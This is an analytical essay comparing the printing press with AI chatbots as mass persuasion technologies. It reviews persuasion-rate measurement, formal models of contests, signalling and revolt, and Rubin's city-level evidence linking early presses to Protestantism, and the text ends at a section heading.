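# Mass persuasion technology and political instability, from early print to AI

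## Background: measuring persuasion and political instability

A mass persuasion technology is a tool that greatly lowers the cost of putting arguments before many people. The printing press did this in the fifteenth century and radio in the twentieth. Chatbots built on large language models are the latest case. They can write a pamphlet or argue with a reader for half an hour at almost no cost. Discussions of AI single out the press because, within a lifetime of its spread, Western Christendom had split and was at war. They raise the question of whether cheap AI persuasion will bring similar political instability. Political instability here covers revolt, organised violence, persecution, the breakdown of a regime and a sudden loss of authority by established institutions. A change in vote shares alone does not count.

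### The analogy between print and AI

*Persuasion Tools* (2020), by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is an early and fairly cautious comparison of AI with older persuasion technologies. He compares persuasion and the public's defences against it to weapons and armour, where the advantage has shifted back and forth over the centuries. Print, and later radio and the internet, arguably shifted it towards the persuaders. He repeats the suggestion that the press helped to cause Europe's religious wars and that radio helped the violent totalitarian movements of the twentieth century. AI could shift the advantage again, because a program can learn which approach works on which kind of person from millions of conversations, far more than any human propagandist has had. His forecast is milder than these historical examples. He expects the tools to improve slowly, defences to improve too, and societies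 to become somewhat worse at reasoning together, which he argues could still raise the risk of revolution and sectarian conflict.

Other writers focus on a particular catastrophe. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), an essay from a US think tank, discusses the English Civil War of the 1640s, which it says coincided with a surge in printed output about two centuries after the press was invented. Parliament's controls on printing almost completely collapsed in 1643, and religious radicals could then find like-minded people and organise against the Church. The essay describes similar conditions in the present-day United States, where ideological camps are hardening and people quarrel over censorship. Its second part adds a more recent precedent, the internet and the Arab Spring revolts. The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses the witch hunts of roughly 1500 to 1700.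 According to Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, his book *Nexus* traces them to printed tales of a vast satanic conspiracy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses the Thirty Years' War, but only as an aid to thinking about resistance to a disruptive technology.

These versions of the analogy seem a little too easy. They connect print with events up to two centuries after its invention, and early modern Europe was seldom at peace for long, so a period that long will always include some catastrophe. A testable version has to specify what kind of upheaval print caused, and after how long.

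People have long argued over whether printing causes political instability. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* quotes a Reformation-era Protestant who held that nothing shook the papacy so much as reading, preaching and knowledge, which he called the fruit of printing. Four centuries later, the historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, who greatly admired the press, called the thesis that it produced the Reformation "ridiculous". The economist Jared Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2012) quotes that verdict to dispute it. *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge* (2025), by the book historian Sonja Drimmer, dismisses as a slogan the story, popular with AI promoters, that Gutenberg freed medieval minds and AI will do the same for modern ones.

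Even agreement about the effects of printing in the sixteenth century would not settle the question about AI. In an interview with Gardels, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari says that people decide what a press prints, whereas an AI system starts to make such decisions itself. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen counts the Wars of Religion among the harms of the press, but would still take the press "in a heartbeat". He adds that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea of what it would bring, and he has no more faith in today's forecasts about AI.

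Recent work on AI divides along similar lines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists "super-persuasion" among the developments that could damage a society's ability to make good decisions, and notes how much is spent on persuasion, perhaps ten billion dollars a year on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising. By contrast, *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that most people will continue to read little political news and that lasting changes of opinion at scale will remain difficult. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports the result in its title but says the consequences are hard to predict, because they depend on who gets the best systems, whom they target and what safeguards are in place.

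### From Gutenberg to the pamphlets

Johann Gutenberg invented his press in Mainz around 1450, and his Bible was on sale by 1455. By the end of the century, 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press, and printers had produced nearly eight million books, perhaps more than scribes had copied in the previous thousand years. Book prices fell by around 85 percent, although Rubin notes that better papermaking and oil-based ink also contributed.

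For more than sixty years, printing did the Catholic Church little visible harm. Most printed books were religious works in Latin, and the Church was one of the printers' biggest customers, ordering indulgences, papal bulls and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. On 31 October 1517, Martin Luther issued his Ninety-five Theses against abuses in the Church. By the end of that year, printers as far away as Basel had set his writings in type. Between 1517 and 1520, his 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies.

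Pamphlets, cheap to buy and easy to carry, were the characteristic product of these years. Historians' estimates, collected by the economist Qiyi Charlotte Zhao in *Rethinking “Distance From”* (2023), put production at about ten million copies between 1518 and 1530. A separate estimate gives at least 10,000 editions between 1500 and 1530, averaging 1,250 or more copies each. That is at least 12.5 million copies over a longer period, so the two roughly agree. The language had also changed. In a sample of 904 editions of Luther's pamphlets, 86.5 percent were in German. The number of copies is a poor guide to the size of the audience, though, because preachers spread the message from the pulpit and people read pamphlets aloud in public. Some historians think that Reformation ideas spread mostly by word of mouth.

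### Opinion, behaviour, institutions and violence

Writing about print and AI often conflates four outcomes: changes in what people think; changes in what they do, such as whether they vote or which sermon they attend; changes in institutions, as when a city council adopts a new church or a government falls; and armed violence. Political instability includes violence and institutional change sudden enough to count as a collapse of authority, but not changed opinions or votes, even if they lead to it.

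In the German Reformation, these outcomes did not always occur together, and even a perfect measure of the average shift in opinion would have predicted them poorly. Rubin describes how the new faith usually took hold in a city through a small group of learned priests and scholars, and how councils in places such as Strasbourg and Ulm brought in sympathetic preachers. A few well-placed converts could change an institution without a majority. The Reformation failed in Cologne, although the city was one of the empire's early centres of printing. The Peasants' War of 1524 to 1526 spread through most of Germany even though Luther, the most famous author of the day, rejected the peasants' grievances.

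### The persuasion rate

Economists who study changed behaviour have a common unit for it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow, in *Persuasion* (2009), a survey of research on consumers, voters, donors and investors, report results wherever they can as a persuasion rate: the share of people who change their behaviour because of a message, among those whom it reaches and who were not already behaving that way. The formula is

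f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

T is the treatment group, which gets the message or gets more of it, and C is the control group. yT and yC are the shares of each group that behave in the way the persuader wants. eT and eC are the shares that receive the message. y0 is the share that would behave that way without the message, so 1 − y0 is the share left to convince.

Suppose a partisan television station reaches 40 percent of the people in one area and nobody in a similar area next door. Support for the station's party is 54 percent in the first area and 50 percent in the second. The persuasion rate is 100 × (0.54 − 0.50)/(0.40 − 0) × 1/(1 − 0.50), or 20 percent. Out of every 100 residents in the first area, 40 watch the station. Of those 40, 20 would have backed the party anyway, and the station persuades four of the other 20.

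A change of four percentage points and a persuasion rate of 20 percent can describe the same event. In a more extreme example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, a mailing raises turnout in its target group by one percentage point, but it reaches only a tenth of the group, and 80 percent of the group would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is 50 percent, because the mailing persuaded half of the people it reached who would not otherwise have voted. Adjusting for exposure also makes results that look far apart comparable. Three studies of partisan news found effects on vote share of 0.4, 2.2 and 11.2 percentage points, but their persuasion rates all lie between about 10 and 20 percent. The percentage-point change matters more for the outcome of an election, while the persuasion rate better measures how strongly a message affects the people who receive it.

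The formula comes from a simple model in which exposure is random and everyone still unconvinced has the same chance f of being persuaded if exposed. The share of group i that acts is then yi = y0 + ei × f × (1 − y0). Subtracting the control group's equation from the treatment group's and rearranging gives the persuasion rate. Often y0 is unknown because some of the control group also saw the message, so researchers use yC instead. This changes the result little when few people in the control group were exposed. If the station in the example reached 50 percent of the first area and 10 percent of the second, the correct y0 would be 49 percent, and the persuasion rate would be 19.6 percent instead of 20.

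The assumption that everyone is equally persuadable is harder to accept. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* defines the causal persuasion rate as the probability that a message leads a person to act, given that the person would not have acted without it. The paper shows that the usual formula generally does not estimate this rate and often overstates it. To see how, suppose half of all residents in the example back the party anyway, but viewers choose what they watch and may not resemble their neighbours. If only ten of the 40 viewers already supported the party, 30 were open to persuasion, and four converts make a rate of 13 percent. If 30 already supported it, only ten were open to persuasion, and the same four converts make a rate of 40 percent.

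### Shifts on opinion scales

Many experiments on AI persuasion measure opinion instead, a kind of evidence that DellaVigna and Gentzkow largely set aside. Participants typically rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the result is the average shift in percentage points. An average shift of five points could mean that everyone moved by five points or that one person in twenty went from 0 to 100, so it does not show how many people changed sides.

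The same average shift in opinion can change many votes or none, depending on how opinions are distributed. Suppose everyone's rating of a proposal rises by five points, and people vote yes when their rating is above 50. If ratings were spread evenly over the scale, about five voters in a hundred would switch from no to yes. In a polarised electorate, with half the ratings below 20 and the other half above 80, nobody would switch. If most people started at 48, most would switch and the proposal would pass.

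Researchers also report shifts in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a five-point shift equals 0.2 standard deviations. If answers lie closer together and the standard deviation is 10 points, the same shift equals 0.5. This unit lets readers compare studies that used different scales, but it makes an effect look bigger where people agreed more to begin with. It also doesn't measure the effect on votes. A changed opinion affects a vote only if it lasts, survives the other side's reply, and concerns something the person cares about enough to let it decide their vote.

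### How studies separate cause from coincidence

Advertising research shows why study design matters. Studies that compare advertising budgets with sales over time often find large effects. But firms set those budgets with sales in mind, so the two can rise together even if the adverts have no effect. In the early 1960s the brewer Anheuser-Busch tested different amounts of advertising in different markets. Sales rose both where it advertised more and where it advertised less. According to DellaVigna and Gentzkow, the firm then cut its advertising in most markets.

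Random assignment is the cleanest way to isolate a message's effect. Chance decides who gets the message, so the groups resemble each other on average in everything else, including traits nobody measured. A difference too large to be luck must then come from the message. Even a large trial may not rule out luck, however. In one with more than 1.5 million Yahoo users, the group assigned to see a retailer's adverts bought 3 percent more than the control group, but the researchers could not rule out chance. Only 64 percent of the assigned group saw the adverts, which appeared only on certain websites.

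Such gaps between assignment and exposure are normal in a field experiment, a randomised study of people in conditions close to their ordinary lives. In a survey experiment, researchers recruit and usually pay participants, randomly assign them a message or a conversation, and then question them. Nearly everyone receives the message because reading it is part of the study. Survey experiments therefore measure how a message affects people who attend to it, but provide little evidence of how many people would attend to it in ordinary life.

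In a natural experiment, chance or geography determines who is exposed to a message. For example, a hill may block a television signal, so towns on one side get a channel that similar towns on the other side do not. The researcher has to argue that the towns were similar.

An instrumental variable helps researchers find accidental variation in messy historical data. Rubin finds that cities with an early press were much more likely to turn Protestant. But early printers favoured big commercial and university towns, which may have been more open to the Reformation even without print. Rubin therefore uses distance from Mainz as an instrument, because cities near Gutenberg's workshop there tended to get presses sooner. If distance from Mainz affected religion only through printing, then the part of the press's spread that distance predicts is free of the influence of wealth or literacy. The method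 depends on this assumption, which no statistical test can fully confirm. Zhao warns that neighbouring places resemble each other in so many ways that distance from almost any point can appear to explain the spread of an idea.

Some outcomes allow much better evidence than others. Researchers can randomly assign people to talk with a chatbot and measure their opinions an hour later or, with more effort, randomly assign canvassers' visits and check public records of who voted. They cannot randomly assign a civil war, so to study institutions and violence they rely mainly on accidents of geography and history, which provide few cases and leave many rival explanations. Experiments also change one thing for a few people while the rest of society stays the same. When a whole society gets a new medium at once, rival preachers and parties get it too, and censors respond.

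## Theories of what cheaper persuasion does to politics

Formal models can show what would happen, under stated assumptions, when parties, governments and audiences all respond to a new medium at once. Contest models describe rivals who respond to each other, signalling models describe readers who learn to be suspicious, and coordination models describe people who will join a revolt only if enough others do. Their conclusions about cheap persuasion differ, mostly because their assumptions differ about who gets the new tool and how easily people are fooled.

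### Contests between rival persuaders

Suppose two parties compete for votes, and party A's gain from campaigning is

b × ln(A/B)

Here A and B are the numbers of messages the two parties send, ln is the natural logarithm, and b measures how readily voters respond. In this example, b is 0.5 percentage points of vote share. If both parties send 1,000 messages, the ratio A/B is one, its logarithm is zero and neither side gains. The same is true if AI lets both send 100,000. If only party A can send 100,000, it gains 0.5 × ln(100), or about 2.3 percentage points. That could decide a close election, but it is a small gain from a hundredfold increase in messages, and each further doubling adds only about 0.35 points.

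*Persuasion as a contest*, by the economists Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012), derives contests of this kind from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. *Contested Persuasion*, a later chapter by the same economists, sets out the steps. A voter starts with some odds that A is the better choice and multiplies them by k × (eA/eB)^m, where eA and eB are the amounts of evidence from each side, k is the voter's bias towards A's evidence, and m is the voter's sensitivity to the balance. Taking logarithms turns (eA/eB)^m into m × ln(eA/eB). If evidence grows in proportion to output and the voter is nearly undecided, a b of 0.5 percentage points corresponds to an m of 0.02. Doubling one side's evidence then raises the odds in that side's favour by only 1.4 percent.

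In this model, the side that is right produces evidence more easily, and its advantage is larger where voters are well informed and the media filter out false statements. That advantage stays the same when both sides increase their output by the same factor. If the side that is right has 1.5 times as much evidence as the other, it still has 1.5 times as much after both multiply their output by a hundred.

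Equal improvements cancel out when the outcome depends on a ratio, but Skaperdas and Vaidya also derive a version in which it depends on the difference between the two sides' chances of finding a convincing piece of evidence. Suppose the richer side's chance is 10 percent and the poorer side's is 5 percent. If cheaper tools multiply both chances by ten, the gap grows from 5 percentage points to 50. If the tools improve further, until both sides are certain to find something, the gap disappears. Equal improvements could therefore help the richer side at first and then stop helping it.

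The total number of messages may also matter less than who sees which. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (2025) describes how a challenger who knows what different groups of voters want can privately send each group different information. Without being unusually eloquent, the challenger can win over voters with directly opposed preferences, and so win an otherwise unwinnable election. A rival who sent as many messages but knew less about the voters would not cancel out this advantage.

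The ratio model would be doubtful if both sides' output rose evenly and votes still swung heavily, or if one side produced a hundred times as much as the other and gained nothing. Applying the model to the 1520s requires comparing how much Luther's side and the Church's defenders printed. The estimate of ten million pamphlets does not provide that comparison.

### Limited attention and three kinds of saturation

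The formula has no upper limit, so a large enough ratio would give party A more than 100% of the votes. Real audiences impose limits, and writers on AI persuasion often call all of them "saturation", but distinguishing three of them helps.

Message saturation occurs when sending more messages to the same people adds little. Suppose a voter reads ten political messages a week, chosen at random from those sent by two parties. The voter reads about five from each party whether each sends ten or 1,000. If party A sends 1,000 while party B sends ten, the voter reads an average of about 9.9 messages from A. Sending a million more would raise that average by at most 0.1.

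Audience saturation occurs when a persuader runs out of people who might change their minds. If only six voters in a hundred are open to persuasion and they start evenly divided, no campaign can gain more than three percentage points. With b at 0.5, party A would need about 400 times its rival's output to reach that limit.

Skill saturation occurs when a more capable persuader does no better than a less capable one with the same listener and the same amount of time. It is distinct from the other two kinds of saturation. A party whose leaflets already reach every home might still gain from a better argument. Even a very skilled persuader would gain nothing from an audience made up entirely of existing supporters. Campaign trials that add one more leaflet or advert to a busy election mainly test message saturation, so a small effect in them is weak evidence about what a much better persuader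 could do.

The need to get voters' attention also limits how far cheap AI lowers the cost of winning a vote. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that running the model costs about $0.05 per conversation. Getting people to agree to talk to a chatbot costs much more. Recruiting them on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, brings the total to about $2.39 per conversation. If each conversation moves votes by five percentage points, as the paper assumes, that is about $48 per vote. Free computing would reduce it only to about $47.

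By the same paper's estimate, video adverts cost about $100 per persuaded voter, about twice as much as the chatbot. That comparison assumes that an effect measured among paid participants would carry over to an election. The barrier of paying for people's attention would matter much less if they were already talking to a chatbot for some other purpose.

### Signalling and the loss of trust

Voters in the contest model take evidence at face value and don't ask why there is so much of it. Skaperdas and Vaidya note that much of economics assumes the opposite, that sophisticated audiences discount political advertising so heavily that it has no effect. Signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence applied to job markets in the 1970s, explains when such discounting makes sense. A message is informative if honest or capable senders are more likely to send it than dishonest or less capable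 ones, usually because sending it is harder or more expensive for the second group.

Suppose a reader receives a detailed, well-written warning about a politician and initially thinks the story is as likely to be true as false. People with a true story produce such a document 80 percent of the time, and people with a false one do so only 20 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the reader should now put the probability that the story is true at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80 percent. If AI lets people with a false story produce the document 80 percent of the time as well, that probability falls to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.8), or 50 percent, the same as the reader's initial estimate.

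Before the change, a missing document was also informative, because it lowered belief to 20 percent. Average belief was therefore 68 percent for true stories and 32 percent for false ones. After the change, it is 50 percent for both. The average across all stories was 50 percent in both periods, so a careful public is no more credulous than before, but it can no longer tell true stories from false ones. True stories fare even worse with readers who started out sceptical. Someone who gave a story a 20 percent chance of being true would once have moved to 50 percent on seeing the document, but now stays at 20 percent.

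Hiring provides a real case of AI making a signal less informative. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied job applications on an online platform. Before generative AI, employers strongly preferred applicants who tailored their applications. Afterwards they did not, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job. Galdin and Silbert add that the damage depends on incentives. Where competition for jobs is fierce, applicants have a strong reason to use AI to send the best signal they can, so a signal that once took effort stops being informative.

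Voters probably adjust more slowly than employers, because an employer learns within weeks whether a worker was any good, while a reader of political claims may never learn which were false. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, despite the wide use of generative AI. In the numerical example, readers who kept their confidence at 80 percent after the true figure had dropped to 50 percent would be overconfident by 30 percentage points until they adjusted. Deceivers would benefit most during that interval, when forgery is already cheap but trust is still high.

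If readers stopped treating polish as a sign of credibility, they would be better protected from false messages, but a genuine warning from an election office would carry no more weight than a forged one unless the office could prove its identity in a way others could not copy. A sudden enough loss of trust would count as a collapse of institutional authority, and so as political instability, even though nobody had been persuaded of anything. The signalling account would be less credible if readers kept giving polished messages the same weight for years after learning that anyone could produce them. Direct measurements of audience distrust are a better test than hiring decisions, which are only an analogy.

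### Coordination and revolt

A small change in belief has a small effect in both of these models, but it may have a large effect on a revolt, because each person's decision to join depends on how many others have joined. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. In a crowd of 100 with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, and those two bring in the next, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins.

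The average threshold in the two crowds differs by 0.01. A survey could not detect that difference, and researchers measuring the average effect of a message would dismiss it. But if a message lowered one person's threshold from 2 to 1, a broken window would lead to a riot of 100 people, and a message that raised it back to 2 would prevent the riot.

Granovetter also considers thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation is below about 12.2, the riot stops at around six people or fewer. Just above that value, it grows to nearly 100 people, even though the average threshold is the same. This matters for the contest model, in which equal efforts by two sides cancel out. Those efforts would leave the average unchanged, but they could still widen the spread if half the population hears mostly from one side and half from the other.

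Real crowds are less regular than these examples. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, about 37 percent contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14 percent stop at one rioter. So just over half of the crowds drawn from the same population produce little or no rioting. The number of attempts therefore matters a great deal. If each incident has a 10 percent chance of becoming a large riot, ten incidents have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one. A technology that only multiplied calls to action could make a large riot likely.

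These results partly depend on people following their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people occasionally join too early or hold back when their threshold has been met. With a little randomness, one missing person no longer stops a crowd that is otherwise ready to act, and outcomes become more predictable. The randomness can also start a revolt in a group with no natural instigator, and this effect grows with group size. In large populations, the strength of the underlying grievance may therefore matter more than Granovetter's crowd of 100 suggests.

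Governments also try to influence these decisions. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2011) models a regime that falls if the share of citizens who rebel exceeds its strength. Each citizen sees a slightly inaccurate report of that strength and rebels if success looks likely enough. Suppose citizens want at least an even chance of success, and the errors in their reports have a standard deviation of 0.01. Without propaganda, 84 percent of citizens rebel against a regime of strength 0.49, which falls, while 16 percent rebel against a regime of strength 0.51, which survives. If the weaker regime could secretly raise every report by 0.02, it would survive too.

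In Edmond's model, citizens know that the regime distorts the news and allow for it. They cannot correct for it fully, because regimes of different strength distort by different amounts and citizens cannot pool everything they have seen. This is an important exception to the reassuring side of signalling theory, because it shows that even rational suspicion leaves some room for propaganda when people are trying to guess what others will do.

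A new medium's effect on a regime then depends on both the quantity of information and its reliability. Radio and mass newspapers under the totalitarian governments of the early twentieth century brought more information from more obedient sources, and both changes helped the regime. Social media also brought more information, but from less obedient sources, so the two changes had opposite effects. In Edmond's model, a percentage rise in reliability has twice the effect of the same rise in quantity. If both rose by 10 percent, the regime would be worse off, but if quantity rose by 30 percent and reliability by 10 percent, it would be better off. Applied to chatbots, the model implies that control of the systems matters more than the amount of text they produce.

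Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, add an opposition leader who also sends messages. The outcome depends on the ratio of what the leader would gain from the regime's fall to the cost of messages. When that ratio is 0.1, a regime needs a strength of about 0.59 to survive. If the opposition's messages become ten times cheaper, the ratio rises to 1 and the regime needs about 0.88, so many governments that were safe before would fall. But this example makes only the opposition's messages cheaper. The same equations imply that if the regime's costs also fall tenfold, the required strength stays at 0.59, much as in the contest model. In either case, very strong regimes survive and very weak ones fall, whatever messages are sent.

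These numbers should be read with some caution because Lukyanov and Makhmudova treat citizens as taking every message at face value, an assumption they call a serious drawback. They also write that a regime on the brink of collapse refrains from propaganda, but their formula for that case has both sides sending equal, positive amounts of it.

In the model of *Authoritarian Propaganda and Social Networks*, propaganda has the most impact when news spreads between citizens either very little or almost completely. Coordination models in general are hard to refute because nobody can observe thresholds directly and nearly identical crowds may behave quite differently. They would lose support if unrest usually grew in proportion to average discontent, with few sudden jumps.

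### Rulers who choose how divided a country is

Most models take the persuader's goal as given, usually more votes or fewer rebels. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky 2025) asks what level of public agreement a ruling elite would create if it could reshape opinion. In the model, the elite needs majority support for its policy but does not know which policy it will prefer next year, and doubling a shift in opinion more than doubles the resources it takes.

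Suppose the elite gains 1 from getting its way, and shifting support by a fraction x of the public costs 25x². If 80 percent of people support a policy that the elite has come to dislike, bringing support down to 50 percent costs 2.25, which is more than the elite would gain. From 60 percent, it costs only 0.25. An elite that expects to change its mind therefore benefits from a nearly evenly split public, because it can then change the majority in either direction by shifting only a few people. Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and that it moves opinion towards one faster when persuasion is cheaper.

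Competition between elites can reverse this and protect against polarisation, but only while persuasion remains fairly expensive. If two opposed elites alternate in power, an evenly split public is easy for the next government to recapture, so the present one may prefer a majority too large for its rival to pay to overturn. If shifting a share x of the public costs 25x², the rival will pay to shift at most 20 percent, and a majority of 70 percent is safe. If the cost falls to 5x², a safe majority needs about 95 percent. Below 4x², even unanimity is not safe. In Kunievsky's simulations over long periods, opinion can settle near consensus when persuasion is expensive but converges on an even split when it is cheap.

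The argument is original, but it has limited relevance to political instability. Polarisation here means only that people are evenly divided over a policy, which they can be without hating each other or taking up arms. The model also ignores any benefit a ruler gets from looking popular. In Belarus in 2020, the authorities announced that Alexander Lukashenko had won more than 80 percent of the vote. Lukyanov and Makhmudova recount that this result was so implausible that it set off widespread protests. If a government with cheap and effective propaganda kept a large, genuine majority for decades while often changing its policies, that would be strong evidence against Kunievsky's model of a single elite.

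### Conditions for stability

Equal access to persuasion tools favours stability in both the contest model and the model of rival propaganda, but the effect also depends on whether citizens hear both sides. If most do, opposing messages can cancel within each person's mind. If most hear only one side, the messages cancel only in the national average, and Granovetter's bell curve shows that a steady average gives little protection against revolt. The risk of revolt could therefore grow even while the parties are perfectly matched and the polls are stable.

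Access to a new persuasion tool is rarely equal at first, and even a temporary lead can be decisive if it coincides with a disputed election or a weak government. Catching up later does not undo a revolt that has already succeeded. A sudden jump in capability gives rivals much less time to copy the tool, and readers much less time to become more careful, than slow adoption does.

The most dangerous combination in these models is a moderately strong government, a persuasion tool that only one side has, and an audience that still trusts what it reads. Strong institutions that can identify themselves in ways that are hard to forge are much safer, even when a lot of propaganda is circulating. Cheaper persuasion alone does not determine the result in any of the models, and none of them gives the actual value of b, the speed at which readers learn, or the distribution of thresholds in a real population.

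## City-level evidence that printing spread Protestantism

The simplest argument that print made the Reformation is that Luther had printers and earlier reformers did not. The Prague preacher Jan Hus attacked the sale of indulgences and called for a return to the Bible a century before Luther did. The Church burned him in 1415, and the pope and the emperor kept his movement from spreading beyond Bohemia. *Causes and consequences of the Protestant Reformation* (Becker, Pfaff and Rubin, 2016) describes similar ends for the Waldensians and the Lollards.

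Luther had other advantages too. Frederick the Wise, the ruler of Saxony, refused to hand him over to Rome, and the Ottoman threat to central Europe made the emperor readier to grant concessions. Comparing a few reform movements that failed without print with one that succeeded with it cannot show which advantage mattered, and historians have long disagreed about print's role. Rubin counts Elizabeth Eisenstein among the defenders of a causal link. She thought that print increased the demand for reform as well as the supply of arguments for it, by strengthening the urban middle classes and letting readers quietly join causes that had no advocate in their own parish. Febvre and Martin dismissed the link outright, and the social historian Robert Scribner put far more weight on the spoken word.

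Comparing cities is a better way to test printing's effect than comparing a few heretics. Within a few decades, several hundred towns, only some of which had a press, faced the choice of whether to adopt Protestantism.

### Presses in 1500 and Protestants in 1600

Rubin's 2012 draft covers 756 cities in western and central Europe. For each one, he records whether it had at least one press by 1500 and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. The 1500 cut-off excludes presses that arrived because a town had already turned Protestant. The measure is crude, however, because it treats Cologne, with 591 known editions from the 1490s, the same as a town where a single printer had worked briefly.

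The raw numbers do not favour the thesis. By 1600, 29.8 percent of the cities with an early press were Protestant, compared with 35.1 percent of those without one. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, but it goes the wrong way. (The draft also reports a negative correlation of about 20 points for 1600. That figure comes from a regression with no constant term, which in effect assumes that half the cities without a press turned Protestant, so the five-point gap is the one to go by.)

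City size explains part of this. More than half of the cities with at least 10,000 people had a press, compared with 13 percent of smaller ones, and big cities were less likely to turn Protestant whether or not they had a press. Among big cities, 24.8 percent of those with a press were Protestant by 1600, compared with 16.5 percent of those without one. This difference is consistent with printing having spread Protestantism, but it could be due to chance. Among small cities, there was almost no difference.

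A city's location also affected whether it became Protestant. *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform* (Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, 2021) lists the ten cities that printed most before 1500: Venice, Paris, Rome, Cologne, Leipzig, Lyon, Augsburg, Strasbourg, Milan and Nuremberg. Six of them were Catholic in 1600. Rome was unlikely to turn Protestant however much it printed, so a fair comparison has to be between cities in the same part of Europe.

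The pattern within the German-speaking lands seems to fit the thesis better. Seven of the ten biggest printing centres of the 1470s were Protestant by 1530, compared with a third of German-speaking cities overall. Of the cities that printed religious pamphlets between 1517 and 1530, 43 percent were Protestant by 1530, against 30 percent of the rest. There are exceptions, including Augsburg, which produced more of these pamphlets than any other city but which Rubin classes as Catholic in 1530.

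Rubin then uses regression to compare cities that are alike in the other ways he can measure. He controls for population, whether a city had a university by 1450 and whether it had a bishop by 1517. He also controls for whether the city was ruled by a secular lord, by a churchman or only by the emperor, as Free Imperial Cities were. His other controls are access to water, membership of the Hanseatic trading league, closeness to other markets, differences between regions, and distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate Protestant movement.

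After these adjustments, cities with a press are estimated to be 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 11.0 points more likely by 1600. For 1530, the difference is only 0.1 points. Rubin concedes that he expected the opposite pattern. If pamphlets converted cities, the effect should be largest in the first years, when the propaganda was new.

These comparisons also use only 200 of the 756 cities for 1530, 361 for 1560 and 316 for 1600. The method drops Italy, England, Spain, Portugal, Scandinavia and the Netherlands because a region where every city made the same choice provides no information about what a press changed. Most of the variation comes from the Holy Roman Empire, the loose federation of German and neighbouring lands.

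### Distance from Mainz as an instrument

Rubin suspects that these estimates are too low. Nobody knows how many people could read in each city in 1450. Literate towns attracted printers, but many of the people who could read were churchmen, who had good reason to resist Luther. If presses went mostly to towns that were hard to convert, a simple comparison of towns with and without presses would understate the effect of printing.

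Rubin uses distance from Mainz to address this problem. Gutenberg's assistants and partners kept the recipe for durable metal type to themselves for decades, and they carried the craft outwards as they set up their own shops. Rubin first predicts how likely each city was to have a press, based on its distance from Mainz and its other characteristics. He then checks whether cities with a higher predicted chance turned Protestant more often.

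As a hypothetical example, suppose cities near Mainz were 20 percentage points more likely to have a press than similar cities far away, and 6 points more likely to turn Protestant. If presses explain the whole religious gap, a press raises a city's chance of turning Protestant by 6/20, or 30 percentage points. If something else about the Rhineland explains two of those six points, the true effect is 4/20, or 20 percentage points.

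The real instrument is weaker than the invented one. In Rubin's data, doubling a city's distance from Mainz lowers its chance of having a press by about 13 percentage points. Estimating the effect of a press means dividing by this small figure (0.13), which magnifies any error. If doubling the distance also changed a city's chance of turning Protestant by one percentage point for reasons unrelated to printing, the estimated effect would move by roughly seven or eight points.

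In the 2012 draft, Rubin estimates that an early press raised a city's chance of being Protestant by 52.1 percentage points in 1530, 43.6 in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600. He attributes the decline to politics, the Counter-Reformation and the spread of presses to other cities. The published 2014 article puts the effect at 29 points or more by 1600.

The decline over the century is much less certain than it looks from the three figures. The standard error on the draft's estimate for 1600 is 14 points, so the conventional 95 percent range runs from about 1 point to 56. The range for 1530 runs from about 33 to 71, so the two overlap a good deal.

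The estimate for 1600 also depends on the method. When Rubin uses bivariate probit, another common technique for yes-or-no outcomes, the estimate turns negative, although it is not distinguishable from zero. A statistical check also shows no clear sign that the ordinary 1600 estimate of 11 points needed correcting.

The estimated effect for 1530 rises from 0.1 points to 52.1 when distance from Mainz is used as an instrument for printing. Rubin attributes the increase to the Church's influence, which attracted presses and repelled Protestants. But his regressions already control for bishops and universities, so any remaining Church influence would have to be remarkably strong to explain it. Alternatively, distance from Mainz may be related to something else that made cities receptive to Luther. Rubin found that distance does not predict whether a city had a bishop, was a Free Imperial City,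 lay on water or belonged to the Hanseatic League, or how fast it grew. These checks are reassuring about those factors, but they do not cover literacy.

Errors in the press variable could explain part of the gap between the two estimates. *Print and the Reformation* describes how the first printers produced too many copies of the same few texts, ran out of money and retreated to the major commercial cities. A town with a press in 1480 might have had none by the time Luther started writing, and another might have gained one in 1510. If the records misclassified a tenth of the cities with presses and a tenth of those without, the ordinary comparison would understate the effect, because each group would include cities that belong in the other. The instrumented estimate would overstate it, because it divides by the difference in recorded presses between near and far cities, which would be only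 80 percent of the real difference. A true effect of 23 points would be estimated as 29. If nothing else were wrong with either estimate, the true effect for 1600 would lie between 11 and 29 points.

### Clocks and eclipses

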